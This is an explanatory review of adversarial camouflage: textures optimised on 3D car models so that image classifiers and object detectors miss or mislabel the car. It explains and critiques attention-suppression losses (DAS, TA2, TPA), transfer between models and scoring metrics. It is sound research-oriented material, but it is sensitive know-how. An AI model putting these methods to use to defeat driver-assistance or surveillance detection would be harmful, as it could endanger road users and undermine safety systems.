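# Adversarial camouflage that attacks model attention: how it works, how well it transfers between models, and what physical tests show

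## What adversarial camouflage is and how it is scored

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern, usually for a car, that a computer has optimised to make image-recognition models mislabel or miss the car. It exploits how a neural network processes images rather than blending the car into its surroundings, so it can look garish to people and still stop the software from detecting the car. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras rely on such networks, and researchers compute these patterns to find out how easily the networks fail.

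The pattern descends from the adversarial example, a picture with small, calculated changes that make a network give a wrong answer. If $F$ is the network, $I$ the original picture and $y$ its correct label, the attacker looks for an altered picture $I_{adv}$ such that

$$F(I_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert I - I_{adv} \rVert < \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a limit small enough that a person would not notice the difference. This is a digital attack: the attacker edits pixels after the camera has done its work.

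In a physical attack, the attacker changes the object but not the camera. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of 3D graphics. An object consists of a mesh $M$ (its shape, as a net of small flat faces) and a texture $T$ (the colours on those faces). The network receives the image $I = R((M, T), c)$, where $R$ is the rendering process and $c$ is the set of conditions (camera angle, distance and light). The attacker keeps the mesh, replaces $T$ with an adversarial texture $T_{adv}$, and has little control over $c$. Patterns computed for one fixed image tend to fail in physical attacks because a change in viewpoint or light is enough to disrupt them.

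### A flat patch and a painted surface

Many physical attacks use a patch, a printed pattern stuck on a road sign or held in front of a person. Because a patch is flat and a car has several sides, a patch on the door looks very narrow from near the front bumper and can't be seen from the far side of the car.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much this matters. They rebuilt 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes in 3D from real images. They then placed a patch computed for one view in each scene and rendered the scene from other angles and distances. Patches that worked at the original view often failed outside a narrow range around it. They also compared their renderings with real patches in seven scenes. The usual shortcut, which warps a flat patch inside an existing image, predicted high success at close, slanting views where the real patch almost never worked.

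A pattern over the whole body avoids the geometric problem because some of it is visible from every camera angle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) distinguishes camouflage from patches on this basis. Coverage alone is not enough, though. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, point out that several earlier "full-coverage" methods computed one small pattern and tiled the car with it, which they regard as still patch optimisation. FCA computes the colours for the whole vehicle at once, except the glass, tyres and lights.

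### The models under attack

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, such as "car" or "sandal". A detector draws boxes around the objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family and SSD, predict boxes and labels in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might hold an object and then label the best of them. An attack on a two-stage detector can therefore aim at the proposals as well as the labels.

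Most of these models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and record where each one responds. Newer detectors often use transformers, which cut the picture into pieces and calculate how strongly each piece should influence the others. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of physical attacks, tested 48 detectors of both designs.

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access has neither the weights nor the gradients. Somebody trying to hide a car from a real system would seldom have its weights, so most papers compute the pattern on a source model whose weights are available, then test it on target models that weren't used to compute it. Transfer is the effect that remains on the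 target models, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to increase it.

### From a 3D model to a pattern

Most methods since 2021 share one pipeline. FCA's version runs as follows.

1. A driving simulator supplies pictures of a car in many places, each with a record of where the camera stood.
2. A renderer draws a 3D model of the car, wearing the current texture, from the same camera position.
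3. A mask $m$, equal to 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, combines the drawn car $O$ with the simulator's background $I$: $I_{adv} = m \cdot O + (1 - m) \cdot I$.
4. The source model processes the composite, and a loss function turns its output into a single number. FCA's loss adds up the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the confidence that the box holds any object, and the probability of "car". A further term penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels.
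5. The software traces that number back to each texture colour and shifts the colours so as to lower it.
6. The cycle repeats with other views.

Step 5 needs a differentiable renderer, which allows the error to be traced back through the rendering to the texture. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that in a simple renderer with a fixed camera and fixed light, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant. The whole rendering is then $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture and $M$ is now a table of weights rather than a mesh. Those weights are the derivatives the method needs. Photo-realistic simulators don't provide these derivatives, as *DTA* (2022) notes, so early attacks had to work around this limitation.

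The repetition over views also comes from Athalye and colleagues, who named it expectation over transformation. They do not optimise for one picture. They choose a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations $t$ (rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise) and optimise the average result:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ \log P(y_t \mid t(x')) \big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ d(t(x'), t(x)) \big]$$

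Here $x$ is the original texture, $x'$ the altered one, $y_t$ the wrong label the attacker wants, $d$ the visible difference between the two renderings, and $\lambda$ the weight given to that difference. In practice, the software draws a fresh sample of views at each step and averages over it. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the texture. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated the method with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mostly labelled "rifle".

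Nearly all of this work uses CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), a free simulator for research on self-driving cars. It has its own towns, buildings and vehicles, and its weather and sensors can be adjusted. Wang, Liu and colleagues used it to place a car at 155 points and take 100 pictures at each. They used 12,500 of the 15,500 pictures to compute patterns and 3,000 to test them, and FCA reused the same set. CARLA lets researchers photograph two patterns from exactly the same spot in the same sunlight, which Lian and colleagues consider close to impossible outdoors. However, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a drop in success on a real scale-model car, and attributes most of it to the mismatch between CARLA's scenes and the actual test scenes.

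### What "attention" means here

In this literature, a model's "attention" is a heatmap of how much each region of an image contributed to the score for one label. It is different from the self-attention inside a transformer.

The usual way to compute the heatmap is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of numbers recording where one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight, the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ squares of the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, the operation written ReLU:

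$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Suppose the grid is 2 by 2 and the layer has two channels. For the label "car", the gradients in channel 1 are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. In channel 2 they are −0.2, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.8, which average −0.5. Channel 1 therefore counts as evidence for "car", and channel 2 as evidence against it.

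| Square | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

If the car fills the left half of the picture, all the heat lies on the car, with four fifths of it in the top-left square. A new texture could reduce the heat in that square in two ways. It could weaken the car-like feature. If channel 1 drops from 4 to 1, the heat falls from 2 to 0.5. Or it could add a feature that counts against "car". If channel 2 rises from 0 to 4, the heat falls to zero even though the car-like feature stays at full strength. This example holds the gradients fixed, but a new texture would normally change them too. Attention suppression means optimising the texture to reduce the heat on the car, break it up or move it to the background.

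Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because they want only the evidence in favour of a label. They also note that the map is coarse. On the VGG network, it divides the whole picture into a 14 by 14 grid, so a distant car may occupy only a few squares.

### How researchers score an attack

For classifiers, the score is accuracy, the share of pictures labelled correctly, which means little unless compared with the same model's accuracy on the unpainted car. In the CARLA pictures of Wang, Liu and colleagues, Inception-V3 labelled the unpainted car correctly 74.36 per cent of the time and VGG-19 only 40.62 per cent. An accuracy of 38 per cent on the camouflaged car would therefore be a drop of about 36 percentage points for Inception-V3 but less than 3 for VGG-19.

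The standard way to judge whether a detector's box is correct is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5. The papers on DAS (the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues) and FCA report P@0.5, the percentage of correct detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

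Average precision (AP@0.5) uses the same threshold but also takes the detector's confidence scores into account. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. For example, suppose there are four cars and the detector draws three boxes, which are right, wrong and right in order of confidence. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found two. The two cars it misses count as zero, so in the simplest form of averaging AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 42 per cent. For both measures, a lower figure means a stronger attack.

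Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) also report a "$p_{0.5}$" in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, but their 0.5 is a confidence threshold, and they deliberately ignore the position of the box. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the P@0.5 of later papers.

Attack success rate (ASR) is even harder to compare across papers, because they use different formulas for it. Imagine ten photographs of one car. With the car unpainted, a detector finds it in photographs 1 to 8 but misses it in 9 and 10, where it stands in deep shadow. With the car painted, the detector misses it in 1 to 4 but finds it in 5 to 10. It now finds the car in 9 and 10 because the paint is brighter than the shadow.

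- FCA counts vehicles that the detector found before the attack and lost or mislabelled after it. Taken as a share of those it found at first, that is 4 out of 8, an ASR of 50 per cent.
- Lian and colleagues use 1 − (score under attack / score on clean pictures). With recall as the score, that is 1 − 0.6/0.8, an ASR of 25 per cent.
- A plain count of misses on the painted car gives 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent.

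All three lines score the same pictures. The second formula lets photographs 9 and 10 cancel two of the losses. *CDUPatch* (2025) also lets gains cancel losses, because it uses total counts of detected objects on clean and attacked pictures. Paint can plausibly help a model. When Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised a texture for its appearance, with no attack term, VGG-19's accuracy rose from 40.62 to 50 per cent.

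The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Out of 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and got 2 right, so the success rate is 82 per cent if only "rifle" counts and 98 per cent if any wrong label does. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) proposes a much stricter rule for safety work, under which an attack fails if a predicted box overlaps the true one even slightly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) rejects success rates over video frames as a basis for comparing attacks. It instead averages the detector's highest score per frame, and repeats the test with a blank screen and with random noise to show how much of the effect any covering would have.

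### Two early baselines: CAMOU and UPC

Later papers compare their results with two methods from 2019. One is *CAMOU* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Gradients could not pass through its simulator, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. They alternated between training this network and searching for a pattern that lowered the detection score it predicted. The result is a mosaic of 16 by 16 coloured squares, repeated over the entire car. Zhang and colleagues reported that it hid vehicles in many test cases and transferred to other environments, vehicles and detectors.

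UPC, the Universal Physical Camouflage attack of Huang and colleagues, uses flat patterns and needs no 3D model of the object. It attacks Faster R-CNN in two rounds. The first reduces the number of usable region proposals, and the second also corrupts the labels and shapes of the boxes. The pattern has to stay within a fixed distance of a natural image so that people will take it for decoration. Huang and colleagues tested it mainly on people, but also on two real cars. Faster R-CNN always recognised the plain cars, but recognised the painted ones in only 29 of 120 photographs. The photographs were taken from 8 to 12 metres away and within 45 degrees of straight on. In the tests on people, the effect weakened at wider angles and longer distances.

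Weak transfer between models is the first fault that later researchers found in both methods, and UPC's own results already show signs of it. A pattern that Huang and colleagues computed on a Faster R-CNN built on the VGG-16 network cut that model's rate of correct recognition from 0.95 to 0.04. The rate was still 0.69 on YOLOv3 and 0.78 on a Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-101 instead. On SSD, a different type of detector that also used VGG-16, it fell to 0.13 from a lower starting rate of 0.75. The pattern seems to have exploited VGG-16 more than anything detectors have in common.

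Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, later tested both patterns on newer detectors in CARLA. On YOLOv7, the AP@0.5 was 92.54 for the plain car, 90.00 for UPC, 85.65 for a random pattern, 82.67 for CAMOU and 69.62 for an ordinary, unoptimised camouflage, so CAMOU was less effective than the ordinary camouflage. CAMOU was much more effective on Deformable DETR, a transformer, where it lowered the score from 83.83 to 33.33, compared with 49.91 for the ordinary camouflage. Suryanto and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to regenerate the CAMOU pattern, although their supplement describes a close copy of the original procedure.

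The second fault is that the patterns look conspicuous. CAMOU's mosaic resembles nothing that people put on cars. UPC's pattern for making a classifier predict "bird" contains, on inspection, a recognisable bird's head, the kind of detail that Wang, Liu and colleagues say draws a person's eye. They proposed DAS to address both faults, with the heatmap as its main target.

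## The view that a pattern should attack the attention models share

The DAS paper attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods to their objective, which is to lower the score that one source model gives to the object. The easiest way to do that may be to exploit a quirk in that model's weights, and the resulting pattern has little effect on models that lack the quirk. UPC's weak transfer away from VGG-16 fits this explanation.

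They propose instead to attack the attention that many models share. When networks with different designs process the same photograph, their heatmaps for the correct label look alike, with most of the heat on the object and often on the same parts of it. A texture that reduces the heat on those parts in the source model's map should also work against other models, because it damages evidence they also depend on. If this argument is right, an attacker needs only one source model and never has to query the target.

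Similar heatmaps on clean photographs are not enough, however. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), a paper on digital attacks, argues that the heatmaps of the attacked picture should be similar across models. In its examples, the attacked picture had different heatmaps on the source and target models, and the attack transferred poorly. Two models could therefore produce similar heatmaps for a plain car but different ones for the same car with camouflage paint.

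### Two attacks on digital photographs

Two groups built the idea into digital attacks in 2020. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, wanted to stop adversarial pictures from overfitting to the source model. Their method, the attention-guided transfer attack, starts from the Grad-CAM heatmap. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formulas. Let $H_k^t(x)$ be the heatmap at layer $k$ of the network $f$, for the right label $t$ on the photograph $x$. The attack looks for a small change that turns $x$ into $x_{adv}$ and maximises

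$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{adv}), t\big) + \lambda \sum_k \big\lVert H_k^t(x_{adv}) - H_k^t(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the classifier's error on the correct label, which any ordinary attack is designed to raise. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the squared distance between the new and old heatmaps, summed over the layers.

Earlier attacks of this kind pushed all of a layer's features away from their normal values, whether or not the features were related to the label. According to the survey, this indiscriminate distortion also overfits. Wu and colleagues use a heatmap to weight each feature by its influence on the label, so their attack focuses on features that, in their words, "are likely to be adopted by diverse architectures".

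However, the distance term ignores whether a square's heat rises or falls. In the two-channel example from the first section, the top-left square had a heat of 2. Lowering it to 0.5 adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the sum, and so does raising it to 3.5. On its own, the term would be just as high for a picture that strengthened the evidence for the right label. The classification term has to rule that out, so the heatmap here guides a conventional attack rather than replacing it.

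In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) made the heatmap the main target. They compared heatmaps from VGG-19, Inception-V3 and DenseNet-121, judged them similar, and tried several ways of disrupting them. They computed each attack on ResNet-50 and then counted errors on seven other networks, leaving out photographs that a network already got wrong without the attack. The table shows their results averaged over the seven networks. PGD, in the first row, is a standard attack that only raises the classifier's error.

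| What the attack changes | Average error on the seven target networks |
|---|---|
| Classifier's error on the right label (PGD) | 44.1% |
| Total heat for the right label | 48.3% |
| Shape of the right label's heatmap | 48.2% |
| Heat for the right label minus heat for the runner-up label | 37.8% |
| Log of the first of those heats minus log of the second | 54.1% |
| The log version plus the classifier's error | 57.4% |

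Plain suppression, the simplest version, gained about four points over PGD, a modest gain given that the figure for a single network varied by one to five points between runs. Subtracting the runner-up's heat did worse than PGD, while comparing the same two heats on a log scale gained ten points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the log scale helps because the size of heat values differs a lot between models, and a ratio is unaffected by size. So the benefit of attacking a heatmap depends heavily on the formula. The best version also kept the ordinary classification term.

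Their most striking result came from combining this loss with a technique that computes gradients on several darkened copies of the picture. They altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs using VGG-19 as the only source model, and each of 13 undefended networks misclassified more than 85 per cent of them. This is strong evidence for the shared-attention argument, although the darkened copies account for part of the effect. The attacks were also digital, so they could alter the background as well as the object and had to work from only one angle.

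Later digital attacks still targeted shared features but often measured them in other ways. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a large benchmark, confirms that attention maps can serve as an attack objective, and concludes that the key to transfer is finding and attacking the most critical features common to many models. The best-performing attacks in its test of objectives find and target these features by weighting individual features inside the network.

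The same benchmark also tested several attacks that train a second network to produce the altered pictures. One of them, the Attentive-Diversity Attack, pushes the heatmap away from its original and had an average success rate of 44 per cent across eight classifiers and five defences. Another, LTP, pushes a layer's features away from their normal values without using a heatmap, and averaged 75 per cent. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the heatmap alone, but attacking the heatmap doesn't always seem to be the best way to exploit what models share.

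### DAS: cooling and splitting the hot region

DAS applies the argument to a 3D car. Wang and colleagues take the heatmap from ResNet-50 for patterns against classifiers and from YOLO-V4 for patterns against detectors. They criticize earlier methods for relying on the gradients and weights of one particular model, but their own heatmap does too. How well the pattern transfers therefore depends on how closely other models' heatmaps resemble that one.

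The heatmap formula is a variant of Grad-CAM that sets negative gradients to zero before weighting the channels. In the first section's example, adding a feature that counts against "car" lowered the heatmap values. Here, such a feature has zero weight, so adding it does not lower them. As long as the gradients stay fixed, only weakening the car-like feature lowers the values.

The next step divides the heatmap into connected regions. A connected region is a group of neighbouring pixels that are all hotter than some threshold. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression*, the paper that extends DAS into TA2, describe the procedure, a four-way flood fill:

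1. The software scans the map for a pixel that is above the threshold and has no mark yet, and gives it the number of a new region.
2. It checks the pixels directly above, below, left and right, and gives the same number to any that are also above the threshold.
3. It repeats the check from each newly marked pixel until the region stops growing, then resumes the scan.

Hot pixels that touch only at a corner belong to different regions, unless other hot pixels connect them. A diagonal line of five hot pixels is therefore five regions, while a horizontal line of five is one.

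The loss that DAS minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of regions, $G_k$ the total heat in region $k$, $N_k$ the number of pixels in it, and $N$ the number of pixels in the whole map. Large, hot regions give a high value. Wang and colleagues want the optimiser to do two things, split big regions into smaller ones and lower the heat inside each.

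Take a map of 100 pixels in which everything outside the listed regions is below the threshold.

| Regions in the map | Calculation | Heat in the regions | $\mathcal{L}_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 pixels at 0.9 | 18 / 80 | 18 | 0.225 |
| Two of 10 pixels at 0.9 | average of 9 / 90 and 9 / 90 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Two of 10 pixels at 0.45 | average of 4.5 / 90 and 4.5 / 90 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Two of 10 pixels at 0.9, plus a single pixel at 0.9 elsewhere | average of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.009 | 18.9 | about 0.07 |

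In the first three rows, the loss behaves as intended. Splitting the region cuts it by more than half with no change in total heat, and halving the heat then halves it again. In the last row, it doesn't. The map has one more hot pixel than in the second row and its total heat is higher, at 18.9 instead of 18, yet the loss falls from 0.10 to about 0.07. This happens because the tiny new region adds almost nothing to the sum but raises $K$ from 2 to 3.

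The optimiser would not be drawn to that loophole, because it follows the slope of $\mathcal{L}_d$ rather than its value. As the formula stands, $K$ and $N_k$ are counts that change only in jumps, so no gradient passes through them. The slope is $1/(K(N - N_k))$ for every pixel in region $k$ and zero for every pixel below the threshold. In the first row of the table that is 1/80 per hot pixel. In the second row it is 1/180, so the push on each pixel drops by more than half once the region has split. The slope is never negative, so the loss never pushes a pixel above the threshold. A region splits only when the pixels in some narrow part of it cool below the threshold. The loophole matters more when the loss is used to measure progress, because $\mathcal{L}_d$ can fall without the map getting cooler.

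A bigger mismatch between the formula and its description concerns the car's location. Wang and colleagues say that DAS distracts attention "from target to non-target regions", such as the background, but no term in $\mathcal{L}_d$ identifies where the car is. If the 20-pixel region moved as a block from the car to the sky, the loss would still be 0.225. The loss therefore penalizes high attention on a patch of road as much as on a car door of the same size.

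They also say they want the heat to spread evenly over the whole image, a different aim from moving it to the background. The formula penalizes that too, at least until the heat is thin enough to drop below the threshold. Suppose the same total heat of 18 spreads from 20 connected pixels to 36, at 0.5 each. The loss rises from 18/80 = 0.225 to 18/64 = 0.28. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_d$ instead favors a map with little heat, gathered in small spots.

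Wang and colleagues do show heatmaps in which attention has moved off the object, but $\mathcal{L}_d$ could produce such maps without being designed to. Paint can only act through the car's own pixels, so the optimiser can lower attention most easily on the car. Once it has, whatever attention the background already had becomes the strongest in the image.

The full DAS objective adds two terms to $\mathcal{L}_d$, one that keeps the texture close to an ordinary sticker and one that smooths the colours. Unlike the attack by Wu and colleagues and the best attack by Chen and colleagues, it has no classification term. DAS therefore relies on cooling the heatmap for the right answer to cause errors. If a model can still label a car correctly with a cool and broken heatmap, no other term in the objective pushes it towards a wrong label.

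### TA2: heat for a wrong label

TA2 keeps $\mathcal{L}_d$ and adds a second heatmap, $S^c$, which shows the parts of the image that the source model uses as evidence for some wrong label $c$. The method is designed to concentrate that evidence on the car.

For this it needs to know where the car is. A mask $m$ equals 1 on the area that the camouflage covers and 0 elsewhere. The new term, which Wang and colleagues call the lateral inhibition loss, is in effect

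$$\mathcal{L}_l = \log \sum (1 - m) \odot S^c \; - \; \log \sum m \odot S^c .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the first sum is the wrong label's heat outside the car and the second is its heat on the car. If the totals are 12 outside the car and 6 on it, the loss is log 12 − log 6, or about 0.69. A new texture that swaps the two totals lowers the loss to about −0.69.

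The two heatmap terms don't conflict, even though one lowers the heat on the car and the other raises it, because they act on different maps. $\mathcal{L}_d$ lowers the heat for "car" wherever it is, without specifying where it should go instead. The new term, $\mathcal{L}_l$, raises the share of heat for another class, such as "waffle", that falls on the car.

The label $c$ comes from the picture used as the texture's starting point. In the experiments, this picture was a smiling face, and $c$ was the label a classifier gave it. The picture therefore determines both how the camouflage looks and which false evidence the optimisation is meant to strengthen.

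The log form of Chen and colleagues' loss was similar and came earlier. It compared the heat for two labels over the whole picture, while TA2 compares the heat for one label on and off the car. Because of the log, both losses depend on the ratio between the two amounts of heat, which is a drawback in TA2. Wrong-label heat of 0.02 on the car and 0.01 off it gives a loss of −0.69, the same as 12 and 6. The loss can therefore be excellent when there is almost no evidence for the wrong label, and it doesn't require that label to score higher than "car".

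Wang and colleagues added a term that pushed for the label $c$ and counted how often other models gave exactly that label. The rate was 15.07 per cent on ResNeXt-101, the best case, and 0.09 per cent on Inception-V3. They note that they did not design TA2 to produce a chosen label, and any wrong label is enough to hide a car. Still, the result suggests that the false evidence seldom carries over to another model unchanged.

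Heatmaps for wrong labels are also a problem for the argument from shared attention, which is about heatmaps for the *right* label. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) gives the example of a picture altered on VGG-16 so that a classifier would call it a marmoset. The attack focused on the lower part of a flower crown, but three other models drew their evidence for "marmoset" from "strikingly different regions", and the attack failed on all of them. In the DAS paper, Wang and colleagues similarly found that the heatmap for a wrong label on a photograph of a panda moved off the panda and scattered over the image.

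*Everywhere Attack* addresses this mismatch by planting the false object in every region that another model might use. TA2's loss doesn't encourage this spread. It depends on the total wrong-label heat on the car, which is the same whether the heat covers the whole body or sits in one corner of the bonnet. The mismatch might do less harm to TA2, which needs only to weaken "car", than to the marmoset attack, which had to produce one particular answer. But that doesn't show that models share their wrong-label heatmaps.

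### What the appeal to biology supports

Both papers justify their design on biological grounds. The DAS paper argues that different networks should have similar attention patterns because different people show similar brain activity when they attend to the same stimulus, and artificial networks derive from the human nervous system. Wang and colleagues cite a 1999 brain-imaging study of *auditory* attention for the first premise and a 2015 online manuscript called *Methodology and coronary artery disease cure* for the second. The TA2 paper repeats the argument and both citations.

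The biological argument is harmless as a source of ideas, but it gives no reason to expect two networks to attend to the same things. Shared training and design are a simpler explanation. In these experiments, the classifiers all learned from ImageNet and the detectors from COCO, the two standard collections of labelled photographs, and most of the models were convolutional networks. Models with similar designs that learn the same labels from the same pictures may well come to depend on the same parts of a car. Unlike the biological argument, this explanation also implies that the agreement should weaken on models with a different design or different training data.

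TA2 also borrows the idea of lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells dampen one another. The 1970 paper it cites is about cells in human vision that respond to lines at different angles. For instance, a cell that responds to vertical lines can suppress a neighbour that responds to slightly tilted ones, which sharpens the difference between the two. TA2 treats class labels as the neighbours and claims that stronger evidence for a wrong label suppresses the evidence for the right one.

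Wang and colleagues tested this by altering panda photographs to raise the evidence for unrelated labels such as "washing machine" and "kangaroo", which changed the heatmap for "panda". They then picked 20 labels from each of four groups (animals, plants, vehicles and tools) and raised the evidence for each label in turn on 50 panda photographs. Animal labels lowered the model's confidence in "panda" the most. They conclude that human lateral inhibition exists in deep models too.

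The experiment supports a weaker claim, that labels compete for probability. An ordinary classifier ends with a step that turns its scores into probabilities adding up to 1. If the probability of "washing machine" rises, the combined probability of the other labels must fall, and if the classifier was confident in "panda", that label can fall the furthest. This competition needs no connection between neighbouring units, and the experiment did not test for one. A useful control would have been a plain attack that raised the wrong label's probability by the same amount without using a heatmap.

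If labels close to the true one displace it best, as the panda result suggests, a pattern for a car might work better if it were designed to make models label the car as another kind of vehicle. TA2 instead takes its wrong label from the smiling face, a choice that suits the camouflage's appearance more than the strength of the attack.

### TPA: separate targets for the object and the background

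Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention*, designed TPA for detectors from the start. They argued that DAS's search for hot regions was inefficient on some high-resolution maps. They also argued that attention attacks that compare the right label with another one, such as Chen and colleagues' attack, have trouble when the detector looks for only one kind of object, because there is no other label to compare. This problem would also apply to TA2's wrong-label term.

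Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a single class score, and a detector has no such number. YOLOv3, for example, outputs a long list of candidate boxes, each with a confidence that it holds any object and a probability for each label. For one-stage detectors, Zhang and colleagues add those two figures for every candidate and keep the highest total:

$$y_c = \max\big(C_{obj} + P_{cls,c}\big)$$

Suppose three candidate boxes have object confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and "car" probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7, so the heatmap is computed for the third box. If the texture lowers that box's total below 1.3, the second box has the highest total, and the next heatmap is computed for it. For two-stage detectors, the sum uses the overlap between the predicted and true boxes instead of the object confidence.

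They read these figures before non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector deletes weaker boxes that overlap a stronger one. After that step, a successful attack might leave no boxes, so there would be nothing to compute a gradient from.

A small or distant car can vanish from a deep layer's coarse grid, so TPA computes heatmaps at more than one layer, resizes them to match the picture and adds them up. This suited its CARLA pictures, which had distance settings from 10 to 50, while those for DAS went only to 20.

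TPA is also designed to remove "model-specific noise", meaning heat that reflects a peculiarity of the source model rather than the car.

1. The software makes several copies of the picture and changes each at random, by flipping, shifting or resizing it.
2. The detector processes the copies together, and each copy yields its own heatmap.
3. The software reverses the changes on the heatmaps, so that the car is back in the same place in all of them.
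4. It averages the aligned maps.

In symbols, if $s_i^l$ is the heatmap at layer $l$ for copy $i$ and $\hat{T}_i$ reverses the changes made to that copy, the average over $p$ copies is

$$S^l = \frac{1}{p} \sum_i \hat{T}_i\big(s_i^l\big) .$$

For example, across four copies, a wheel might have heats of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.8. A spot on the roof might have a heat of 0.8 in the first copy and 0 in the others, which average 0.2. The wheel remains a target of the attack, and the spot on the roof has little effect on it.

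*Feature Importance-Aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* had used nearly the same idea in digital attacks. It averages gradients over random transforms of a picture to find the features that matter consistently. Both methods average over versions of the picture while using the same model. This can remove attention that depends on the car's exact position or size, but not a bias that the source model shows in every version. If one detector always gives great weight to headlights and others don't, averaging won't reduce that weight, and only testing another source model could reveal the difference.

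Having cleaned the map, TPA splits it. The object mask divides the total heatmap into a foreground part $S^f$ on the car and a background part $S^b$ everywhere else. Write $\overline{S}$ for the average heat of a part and $\varphi_k$ for the average of its $k$ hottest pixels. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{FAS} = \alpha_1 \overline{S^f} + \alpha_2 \frac{\varphi_k(S^f)}{\overline{S^f}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{BAA} = -\alpha_1 \overline{S^b} - \alpha_2 \frac{\varphi_k(S^b)}{\overline{S^b}},$$

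and the optimiser minimises their sum, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. FAS stands for foreground attention suppression and BAA for background attention amplification. In the foreground loss, the first term goes down when the car cools overall. The second is there because a low average can hide a few pixels that are still very hot. It compares the hottest pixels with the average, and reaches its minimum of 1 when the heat is even. The background loss has the same terms with a minus sign, so the optimiser raises the average heat of the background and also gathers it into hot spots.

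$\mathcal{L}_d$ and TPA's loss can score the same map quite differently. Suppose a car covers 20 pixels of the earlier 100-pixel map, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$, $k = 5$, and a DAS threshold between 0.1 and 0.45.

| Heatmap | $\mathcal{L}_d$ (DAS) | $\mathcal{L}_{FAS} + \mathcal{L}_{BAA}$ (TPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 0.9, background at 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.80 |
| Car at 0.45, background at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
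| Car at 0.1 except for one pixel at 0.9, background at 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Car at 0.1, a block of 20 background pixels at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | 0.225 | −2.20 |

Halving the heat across the whole car lowers both losses. The single hot pixel is a near-perfect result under DAS, but it raises the TPA loss. The average heat of the car drops from 0.9 to 0.14, but the ratio term rises from 1 to about 1.86, which more than cancels the gain. A somewhat larger $\alpha_1$ would make the TPA loss fall instead. In the last row, moving the hot block from the car to the background leaves $\mathcal{L}_d$ unchanged and gives TPA its best score by far, and this result doesn't depend on fine tuning. DAS describes moving attention to the background as its goal, but of the two losses, only TPA's rewards it.

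Paint on a car can raise the heat map's values on the road in two ways, even though the road's pixels stay the same. First, each square of a deep layer's grid depends on a wide area of the picture, so a square on the road next to the car also responds to the car. Second, Grad-CAM's channel weights apply to the whole map. If new paint raises the weight of a channel that responds to lane markings from 0.1 to 0.5, that channel contributes five times as much heat along the whole road.

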